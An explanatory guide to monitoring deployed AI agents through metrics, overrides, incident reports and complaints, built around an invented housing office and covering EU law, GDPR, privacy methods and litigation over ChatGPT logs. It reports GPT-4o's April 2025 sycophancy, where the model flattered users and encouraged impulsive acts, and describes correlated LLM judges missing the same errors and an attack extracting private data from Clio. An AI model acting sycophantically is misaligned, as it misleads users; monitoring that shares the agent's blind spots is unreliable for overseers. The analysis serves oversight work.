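If 30% of harms in each group of the housing office's tenants led to a complaint, tenants with temporary leases would make 18 of the 54 monthly complaints, or a third, although they make only a fifth of the requests. With β at 1.2, the test checks whether their share of complaints exceeds 24%. If λ stays at 0.5, each complaint from a tenant with a temporary lease multiplies the group's score by 1.38, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88. With two groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is 40, and the score would typically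 reach it after about 170 complaints, or three months.

With the complaints the office actually receives, the test would almost certainly never raise that alarm. Tenants with temporary leases make only 10% of the complaints, so their score shrinks by about 8% per complaint. With β at 1.1, the test would eventually flag tenants with permanent leases instead, because they make 80% of requests and 90% of complaints. These tenants report 30% of the harms they experience, compared with an average of 22%, so b has to be at least 1.35. The alarm would therefore indicate only that their rate of harm is at least 1.1 / 1.35, or 0.81, times the average. They could still be less likely than average to come to harm, as they are in this example.

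The assumption about reporting thus protects against falsely concluding that a group suffers more harm, but it does not help a group whose members are harmed and don't report it.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later research found that young men were at the highest risk. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, and β set to 2, the test above would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The researchers conclude that such a test might have found the pattern with less data than the original studies used. But they ran it in hindsight, and in early 2021 someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis.

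They also used 2019 mortgage application data to look for groups in which three large US lenders often refused people with healthy finances. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them for 115 groups. With β at 1.2, the test needed an average of 638 reports when applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, and 403 when they were the least likely. With β at 1.8, the averages were about 16,400 and 4,600. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid.

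A faster version of the test was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first were on average only 5% worse off than the overall population. Every version takes longer to flag a small group than a large one that is equally over-represented.

In these mortgage simulations, the chance of complaining depended on an applicant's finances and not directly on race, sex or age, so they don't show what happens when one group is afraid to complain, the main difficulty in the housing example. The test is useful for deciding which excess of complaints to investigate. If the test flags no group, an office can't treat that as evidence that all groups are doing equally well.

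### Reaching people who don't complain

An organisation can make complaining easier, or it can approach people itself. The invented office could combine several measures:

| Measure | Step it should help with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A notice with every booking that software ranked the request, and how to object | Connecting the harm; finding a route | Writing and translation, plus more complaints to answer |
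| A telephone line and a weekly desk in the larger blocks | Finding a route | About 17 hours a month for 100 conversations of ten minutes |
| A written promise that complaints won't affect lease renewals | Daring to complain | Little money, but the office must keep renewal staff from seeing complaints |
| Calls to a random sample of tenants | All of them, since the office makes the first move | About 43 hours a month for 520 calls of five minutes |
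| A grant to a tenants' association to collect complaints | Daring to complain; correct recording | The grant and training; the office depends on what the association passes on |
| News of what the office changed because of complaints | Willingness to complain again | Staff time and public admission of faults |

Calling a random sample of tenants is the only one of these measures that doesn't rely on people coming forward. The caller should ask for facts, such as when the engineer came and whether the heating works now, because "Are you satisfied?" would only produce another rating. Tenants who don't answer may be the worst off, for instance because they have moved in with relatives to keep warm, so the office should try them again at other times and visit a few.

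Because harm is rare, the office would need many calls to compare the two groups. By the same calculation as for the monthly audits, it would need about 3,100 calls to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7.5 and 15 harms per 1,000 requests. At 260 calls per group per month, this would take a year. The calls would also find about 47 harmed tenants with temporary leases, enough for a rough estimate of how many of them complain.

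The office could find out sooner about its most serious faults by phoning all 400 households that report a heating failure in a month. The calls would take about 33 hours and, in the earlier example, would identify the 20 homes that waited a week.

A tenants' association may hear from people who would never contact the landlord. It can combine several people's experiences and remove their names before it approaches the landlord's office. But it may hear mainly from its members, so its cases are better for discovering problems than for estimating how common they are.

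When the office announces a change, it should say specifically what changed, as in "After nine complaints, a person now reads every report of a leak near a lamp." A message like "We value your feedback" gives a tenant no reason to complain next time. The office should also reply to the nine people individually. Dai and colleagues (2026) mention both public notices and direct contact with the people who complained among the options. The office could also publish summaries of current complaints, which might encourage people with the same problem to come forward. Publishing them could also draw attention to the most common complaints, so the office should record the publication date in its change register.

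There is little evidence on which measures work best. The same paper lists how best to publicise a reporting system and how publicity affects who reports as open research questions. The hypothetical office could introduce the telephone line in half of its blocks first and compare the two halves after three months. It should expect more complaints from the blocks with the line.

### Appeals and reversals

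A complaint describes a problem, while an appeal asks the organisation to change a decision. Appeals are especially useful as evidence because a second person decides whether the first decision was right.

Suppose 50 of the invented office's tenants ask for an earlier visit in one month, and clerks agree in 30 cases. That 60% probably overstates the agent's error rate, because tenants mostly appeal against rankings that look wrong to them, while 30 out of 20,000 probably understates it, because most people never appeal. The office can learn more from the reasons for the reversals. If 18 of the 30 concern damp in a child's bedroom, the agent is probably treating damp as a cosmetic fault.

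The office should then search its action records for similar requests from tenants who didn't appeal. If it finds 200, changing only the 18 decisions that were appealed would leave those 200 tenants waiting because they were less confident or less well informed. Handling each appeal fairly can hide a systematic fault, since everyone who objects gets a good result and the rule stays the same. To prevent this, someone other than the clerks who decide appeals should review the reasons every month and have the authority to suspend a rule.

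Reversal figures can mislead. A clerk who sees the agent's ranking before judging an appeal may be inclined to confirm it. If an office sends a plumber as soon as a tenant threatens to appeal, it will record no reversal, although such cases may be the clearest errors. The office should count these concessions as reversals and record why people withdraw appeals. A fall in appeals is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides, since the office may just have made the appeal form harder to find.

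### Rights under the EU AI Act

EU law will give affected people some help with the first steps. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers of the systems listed in Annex III to inform people when the systems make or help make decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, notes that Annex III includes systems that filter job applications, so the applicant who currently hears nothing should receive a notice. These duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027. They cover people the decision is about, which would probably exclude the neighbour with the dripping ceiling.

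Article 85 gives any person or organisation the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products follow the rules. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. A tenants' association could therefore complain without having suffered harm itself. However, the complainant needs grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act, and a tenant who can easily show that her flat was cold will rarely know whether the provider kept proper logs. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but this doesn't guarantee that it will resolve the individual case. The European Commission's *Recital 170* explains that the right exists alongside the remedies that other EU and national laws already provide.

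Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies if:

- the deployer made a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly;
- the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

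The deployer then has to explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. It will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 because, like the duty to report serious incidents, it depends on rules that have been postponed, though it hasn't been postponed itself.

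An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right to an explanation may have limited impact because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by an equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, considers the right more important in its business manual, since people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both views may be correct, because an explanation could matter a great deal to the few people entitled to one.

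It's unclear whether the invented housing office would have to give explanations, but it could give them anyway. It could tell the family in case 4417: "Our software ranked your request as routine. It used the summer rules, which were out of date. Nobody on our staff checked the ranking." The office can write this only because it kept the action record. If several families ask for explanations and the same outdated rules appear in each one, the office has also found a fault to fix.

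## Keeping monitoring within privacy and purpose limits

Action records, override data, incident reports and complaints all contain personal details, so an organisation should decide what it may do with them before it collects any. Once the data exist, somebody will think of another use for them, and the people they describe can no longer withhold them. Deciding early also helps investigators, because it's easier to agree on emergency access to the relevant conversations before a fault than during one. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its engineers during an investigation in August 2025.

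Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring infringes privacy as one barrier to good practice. Even if an agent's identifier reveals nothing about its user, the timestamps and activity details in an incident report could help an outsider identify them. Activity logs may also hold personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, which limits how much evidence a provider and a deployer can pool.

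### Writing a purpose register

A purpose register has one row for each monitoring claim. The row gives the purpose, the least data that serves it, who may read the data, how long the organisation keeps them and which uses it bars. The invented housing office's three claims might produce these entries:

| Claim and purpose | Least data | Readers | Kept for | Barred uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No home waits more than 24 hours for heating: find late visits | Case number, ranking, times of request and arrival, heating on or off | Repairs manager | Six months | Working out who lives in a flat |
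| No repair above 500 euros without approval: find split bookings | Flat code, type of fault, invoice amounts | Finance officer | Six months | Judging tenants by the cost of their repairs |
| Clerks open referrals the same day: find backlogs | Times of arrival and opening, number of clerks on duty | Head of the clerks' team | Three months | Pay, discipline or ranking of individual clerks |

The office can calculate all three measures without names. If a heating visit is late, the repairs manager can use the case number to look up the tenant's telephone number. The accounts department will have to keep the invoices longer, but the office can still delete the monitoring copy after six months.

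Investigating a fault needs its own row, because finding out why a ranking was wrong may require reading the tenant's full message. If the office listed a single purpose called "monitoring", anyone with access could say they were doing it. When the office drops a claim, it should stop collecting the data for it unless they are also needed for another row.

### What the GDPR requires

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR bear directly on the register. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes need. Storage limitation requires the organisation to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that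 it follows these principles, and a register makes this much easier.

The requirement that data be "adequate" is easy to overlook. A record of case 4417 without the version of the urgency rules would contain less data, but it would be inadequate for its purpose because nobody could use it to find the cause of the delay.

Article 5 treats reuse for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. A recital adds that nobody should use the results for decisions about a particular person. The office could therefore count heating failures by month, but couldn't rely on this rule to pick out one tenant.

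For other reuses, Article 6(4) lists factors to consider:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, especially sensitive data such as health details;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonyms.

An organisation can skip this test if the person consents, or if a law that meets certain conditions provides for the reuse.

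Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The invented office would probably need an assessment, because its agent helps decide how long people wait and its logs contain health details. Where appropriate, the organisation must also seek the views of the people concerned, here tenants and clerks, or their representatives. If the risk would stay high despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

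In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, some of them about using personal data to develop AI. An office should check which text is in force before relying on these rules.

### Three requests to reuse the housing logs

Suppose the invented office has told tenants only that it uses their requests to arrange repairs, and three people then ask for the logs.

The first is an investigator looking for a safety fault, such as the summaries that left out "close to the lamp". This reuse is probably compatible because its purpose is close to the original one, and tenants would expect a landlord to check for dangerous mistakes and would benefit from the check. The investigator should still start with records without names. The office could have avoided the question by naming safety monitoring as a purpose in its original notice.

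The provider wants the logs to train its next model, which is harder to justify. A tenant who mentions a breathing machine does so to get a quick repair. A model trained on that request can sometimes reproduce such details, and they are difficult to remove after training. Using a few hundred redacted requests to correct this office's agent would be easier to justify than using all the logs for a product the provider sells to other landlords. Asking for consent may not help much, since the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and tenants may be afraid to refuse their landlord. The provider could instead train on invented requests that reproduce the same faults.

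In the third request, a manager wants to search the logs for tenants who illegally sublet their flats. Repair messages often reveal who lives in a home, so the search might well work. But tenants would not expect it, and they could lose their homes. Unless a specific law allows it, this reuse is very probably incompatible. It would also damage the monitoring, because once tenants heard about it, a family with a lodger would hesitate to report a leak. A concrete suspicion about one tenant needs a separate investigation with its own legal basis.

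### The risks in each channel

Action records contain whatever tenants write. A message such as "we're away until Sunday, the key is under the pot" helps a plumber get in, but it could also help a burglar. Messages may also describe neighbours who never used the form. The office can collect less of this information by asking a few short questions, such as whether an infant or someone who depends on medical equipment lives in the home, and storing the answers as codes. It still needs some free text, because nobody writing a list of questions would have anticipated the lamp.

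Intervention data can turn into surveillance of staff. The records include how long each clerk looked at a request, how often they disagreed with the agent and which planted errors they missed. These data hardly support ranking the clerks, though a manager may be tempted to do so. Suppose all five clerks are equally good and catch 75% of planted errors in the long run. If each clerk gets eight planted cases a month, each has about an 11% chance of catching four or fewer. In about 45% of months, at least one of the five would do so and look careless through bad luck alone.

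Employment law may give staff a say in this. In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this covers any device suited to such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A review screen that records each clerk's decisions and times would be covered. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Public bodies have staff councils under separate laws with similar rules. An agreement could specify what the screen records and bind the office to its limits on using the results against individuals. The office should reach this agreement before switching the screen on.

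People who send incident reports can still be recognised from the details of the job, so legal protection matters too. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers and contractors who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. But a plumber who reports wet wiring may not be reporting a breach of any law, so he depends more on the office's promise of confidentiality.

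The main danger for complainants is retaliation. The office can keep complaints away from the staff who renew leases and check whether this prevents retaliation. Tenants with temporary leases make 4 recorded complaints a month, or 48 a year. If the office normally refuses to renew one temporary lease in ten, about five of those 48 tenants would be expected to lose theirs even without retaliation. Twelve refusals would need explaining. This check links complaints to lease decisions, which the office otherwise forbids. It therefore needs its own row in the register, and somebody outside both teams should carry it out.

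### Pseudonyms, staged access and reported conversations

A pseudonym replaces a name with a code, and the organisation keeps the key separately. This protects tenants from a casual reader, but not from someone who knows that only one flat in the block has a four-month-old baby and a broken boiler. The records also remain personal data for the office, because it holds the key. Pseudonyms protect five clerks even less, since a rota shows who was at work.

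Staged access limits how many people see more than they need:

| Stage | What the reader sees | Who | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly counts | Managers | Nothing |
| 2 | Coded fields under a pseudonym | Analyst | Reader and time |
| 3 | Full text of one case | Investigator | Reader, time, case number and reason |
| 4 | Name and telephone number | Incident coordinator | The same, plus the result of the call |

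Most questions end at the second stage. To find the 20 mislabelled heating requests, an analyst needs only the rankings, the rules versions and the contractors' notes. If an investigator then reads those 20 messages and 30 others for comparison, the office has read 50 of the month's 20,000 messages, or 0.25%.

The rules need to allow immediate access when someone's life is in danger, with a written reason by the end of the day. Somebody who doesn't use the records should check the access log every month. Reasons for opening a file should be specific enough for that person to verify, such as "leak near lamp, case 5120, checking whether the summary dropped the location" rather than "investigation".

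Some organisations read a conversation in full only if the user has reported it, for example with a "thumbs down" button. This is easy to defend because the user has asked for attention and can see what will happen. But reported conversations are a poor sample. In the earlier example, tenants with temporary leases suffer a third of the harms but make only a tenth of the recorded complaints, so a team that read only reported cases would rarely see their problems. The team could find some of these unreported problems by also reading a small random sample of conversations, with names removed and the sample listed in its own row of the register.

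### Automated summaries of conversations

An organisation can also let a model read the conversations and show staff only the patterns. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this for Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
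3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes every group that still contains private information.

The tool also arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing" and then look at the narrower groups within it. It can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines.

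In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the team knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. The team defined private information broadly enough that a summary pointing to a 15-person business would have counted as a failure. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, the invented office could process a month of requests for about $10.

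These results come from the company that built the tool, and the audit could show only that ordinary use didn't expose anyone. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer guarantees privacy and that formal guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed that a deliberate attacker could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations tested on a local copy of Clio. That figure is weak evidence of how often real users are exposed, but the attack shows that several imperfect filters can all fail together.

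Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but accepted that this type posed a risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that gives outside researchers access to the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. It reported that external auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider the kind of attacker that wider access makes more likely. They want formal guarantees, which a similar system called URANIA already offers.

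A second drawback for monitoring is that discarding small groups also discards rare faults. The five leaks near lamps would probably be missing from the summaries, either because five cases fall below the minimum or because the software files them under "leaks". The office can learn from summaries what most tenants write about, but it still needs incident reports to find the requests where someone's life is at risk.

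The GDPR also still applies to the summarized conversations. A model processes every message, so the office needs a purpose and a legal basis for that processing, even if no employee reads the messages.

### Hiding small counts

Suppose the invented office publishes complaints by type of lease and hides every count below ten, so that neighbours can't guess who complained. The published figures would include the 36 monthly complaints from tenants with permanent leases but omit the 4 from tenants with temporary leases, who suffer twice the rate of harm. A reader might mistake the missing figure for a sign that temporary tenants suffer little harm.

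If the office pools three months of complaints, the smaller group has 12 and the office can publish the figure. But pooling delays publication, so a problem that starts in January becomes public only in April. The repairs manager shouldn't have to wait that long. The minimum should apply to figures the office publishes or circulates widely, and a few authorised people should still see the monthly count of 4.

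Hiding one number isn't always enough. If the office also publishes the monthly total of 40, anyone can subtract 36 and recover the 4, so it has to hide the total or another figure as well. Overlapping periods have the same weakness. A reader with totals for January to March and February to April can calculate how April differs from January, so the office should use separate quarters. It should count people as well as complaints, since one tenant could make all 12. Clio's minimum applies to both accounts and conversations, presumably for the same reason.

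A minimum group size also fails to protect privacy when everyone in the group shares the same sensitive detail. If the office reports that all 12 complaints from one small block concern mould in a child's bedroom, the neighbours will have a good idea of which families have mould.

### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's data went into it. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more protection.

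To publish a count in this way, the office adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. If each person can change the count by at most one, then:

probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction = e^(−εt)

With ε = 1, this probability falls to 5% at t = ln 20, or about 3, so in 95% of cases the noise moves the count by no more than about 3. The 4 complaints would usually appear as a number between 1 and 7, and the 36 as a number between 33 and 39. With ε = 0.1, the margin grows to about 30, which makes the smaller figure useless and the larger one nearly useless.

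The noise distorts a small group's figure proportionally far more than a large group's, but chance already makes the small group's figure uncertain. If complaints arrive independently at an average of 4 a month, the count has a standard deviation of 2 from chance alone. Noise with ε = 1 raises it to about 2.4, which an office that already accepts the chance variation can probably accept too.

Pooling the monthly counts before adding noise gives a more accurate total than pooling them afterwards. One noisy figure for the quarter is usually within 3 of the true 12, whereas the sum of three noisy monthly figures is usually within about 5. Repeated publication also weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. If the office publishes a count with ε = 1 every month, a tenant who complains every month has a total ε of 12 after a year, and the limit of e^12, about 160,000, is too loose to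 give much protection. The office should therefore set a total ε for the year and divide it among the figures it most needs to publish.

None of this is suitable for investigating a case. Adding noise to a published table can protect a complainant, but the coordinator who has to call a family about wet wiring needs the real address.

### The court fight over ChatGPT's logs

How much to keep became a major point of dispute in a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other news organisations joined the case. They wanted to use ChatGPT's output logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025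 (Wang, 2025) directed the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the newspaper's demand to preserve user data sweeping and says it conflicts with promises to users. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and gave access only to a small, audited legal and security team. District judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order standing in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate the amount of infringement. Monitoring teams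 face the same difficulty whenever users decide which records are kept.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also continues to preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the users are.

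The next dispute was over how much of a sample of logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about infringing outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were related.

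Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The unrelated conversations mattered because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers more generally. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order safeguarded users' privacy. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

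In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and had redacted the sample until it was "unusable". OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The main copyright question was still open in early November, when the publishers were awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

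The dispute gives good reasons to keep less data. Users' conversations with a chatbot became evidence in a lawsuit between companies. OpenAI had promised to delete them, but a judge's order overrode that promise. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement escaped the order because OpenAI had never stored their data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected so much data in the first place, or kept it for longer than it needed.

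In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The province of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI because it had closed the shooter's account over violent content in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI says the content didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. Without records of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, a court could hardly judge who is right. But Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge in California ordered most of the material into the public record over OpenAI's objections.

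The invented housing office is unlikely to face lawsuits on this scale, but it has to make the same choice. Keeping every message for years would expose thousands of tenants for the sake of a few investigations, but the family in case 4417 would have had no explanation if the office had kept none. The office could reasonably base the deletion date on how long problems take to come to light. If nine in ten complaints about repairs arrived within two months, it could delete full messages after three months, unless it has suspended deletion for a case, and keep the coded fields longer.

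Whether or not the allegation about redaction is true, it suggests one more precaution. Before deleting any originals, the office could give an investigator the redacted records of a fault it has already solved. If the investigator can't find the old summer rules in the redacted version of case 4417, the redaction has removed too much.

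## Comparing the channels when they disagree

An organisation's monitoring channels will sometimes disagree. The invented housing office, for example, might see complaints rise while its metrics stay steady. To judge how much a disagreement or an agreement means, the office needs to know whether the channels could have missed the same fault.

### Four questions about independence

Two channels are independent with respect to a fault if they have nothing in common that would make both miss it. Four questions cover most of what they might have in common:

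| Do the two channels share... | Invented example of a fault both would miss |
|---|---|
| a data source? | The dashboard and the monthly report both use a booking log that counts every confirmed booking as a visit |
| a definition of failure? | The clerks and the agent follow the same outdated rule, so neither treats damp in a child's bedroom as urgent |
| a technical cause of error? | The agent and the model that judges its rankings misread the same Turkish phrase |
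| a person who gains from good news? | A contractor supplies the arrival times and also decides whether to report a job that went badly |

How useful a check is depends on the fault. A clerk who speaks Turkish is a good check on the agent's reading of a Turkish message, but not on a rule that both of them follow.

A judge built on the same model as the agent is a common case of false independence. In the earlier example, 340 of the office's 17,000 unreviewed rankings were wrong, and a judge that caught 90% of the errors would miss 34. But if 100 of the 340 errors came from misinterpreting descriptions of damp, and the judge made the same mistake, it would miss all 100 plus 24 of the other 240, for a total of 124.

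The number of complaints recorded can also depend on the agent. If the agent sorts incoming messages, it might file "I have been waiting nine days" as a new repair request. The office would then miss complaints in the very cases where the agent misunderstood the tenant. To check, a clerk could read a random sample of 200 messages that the agent did not label as complaints.

### How much agreement between automated judges is worth

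Replacing a judge that shares the agent's mistakes with a model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

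Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared providers. They also found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is assessing will mark the wrong answer as right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much information a panel of such judges provides. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

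effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A ρ of 0 means that the judges' errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 that they are identical. The main panel had ten judges (five open models, each with two prompt styles) and a ρ of 0.206, which makes it equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. This figure describes the loss of information and does not mean that three or four of the judges could replace the panel.

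Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

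A more independent panel of models can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three leading models.

Even a different type of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of general language models are also correlated with those of specialised decision models from two vendors. It cannot establish whether the cause is shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. For the housing office, a clerk who ranks a request without seeing the agent's ranking probably gives a better second opinion than another model would, unless the clerk relies on the same outdated rule.

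### A grid of channels and failures

To find its blind spots, the office can list possible failures and ask which channels could reveal each of them:

| Failure | Metrics | Operator interventions | Incident reports | Feedback from affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tool stops working | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent ranks an unreviewed heating failure as routine | Yes, from arrival times | No | Yes, from the contractor | Yes |
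| Agent splits an 800-euro job into two bookings | Yes, from invoices | No | Unlikely | No |
| Job sheet omits that a leak is near a lamp | No | No | Yes, from the plumber | Unlikely, since tenants do not see the sheet |
| Contractor arrives but does not fix the fault | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Tenant gives up, pays a private plumber and is afraid to complain | No | No | No | No |

The office needs no further checks for a broken booking tool because it would notice one anyway. Three channels cover the heating failure, but two of them depend on the contractor. If the finance officer stopped adding up the invoices, no other channel would reveal the split booking.

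No channel covers tenants who give up. The office could ring tenants who cancel a visit and ask why. It could also ask this question in its calls to a random sample of tenants.

A grid contains only the failures that somebody has thought of. When an incident doesn't fit any row, the office should add a row for it and ask which channels could have revealed the problem earlier.

### What comparisons of real channels have found

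Hospitals have compared their channels more thoroughly than AI companies have. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety*, sorted reports from five sources at one hospital into the same 23 categories. The sources overlapped little:

- staff incident reports highlighted identification problems, especially mislabelled specimens;
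- patient complaints often concerned communication;
- malpractice claims most often concerned clinical judgement, and communication was common there too;
- executives who walked round the wards heard about equipment and supplies;
- the fifth source was the hospital's risk management department, where doctors made half of the reports.

Nurses made most of the staff incident reports and doctors made only 2.5%, so a hospital that relied on that system alone would hear little from its doctors. The study's design may explain some of the lack of overlap. According to CRICO's *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems to Assess Patient Safety* (2010), the malpractice claims covered 1996 to 2006, while the other data covered 22 months.

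*A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* found a similar contrast between 736 incident reports and 235 patient complaints. Rude or otherwise inappropriate behaviour made up 22.2% of the problems in the complaints but only 0.3% of those in the incident reports. Staff seldom reported colleagues for rudeness, so a hospital would have learned about it mainly from patients.

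The closest evidence for AI is the study of Microsoft's cloud services, where people reported more than a third of the generative AI incidents. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported the cases in which a model returned invalid output. But fewer of the monitors' reports went to the wrong team at first (9.3%, compared with 14.3% of people's reports). Engineers also resolved monitor-reported incidents faster, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

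There were about 26 different monitors for every 100 generative AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 per 100 in other cloud services. Counting alarms would therefore overstate how many separate checks Microsoft had.

The data come from one company and end in February 2024, when 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of all faults either channel detects. The hospital studies and this one support using several channels, but none tests whether doing so reduces harm.

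### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, despite conflicting evidence about it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got through the company's review.

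OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

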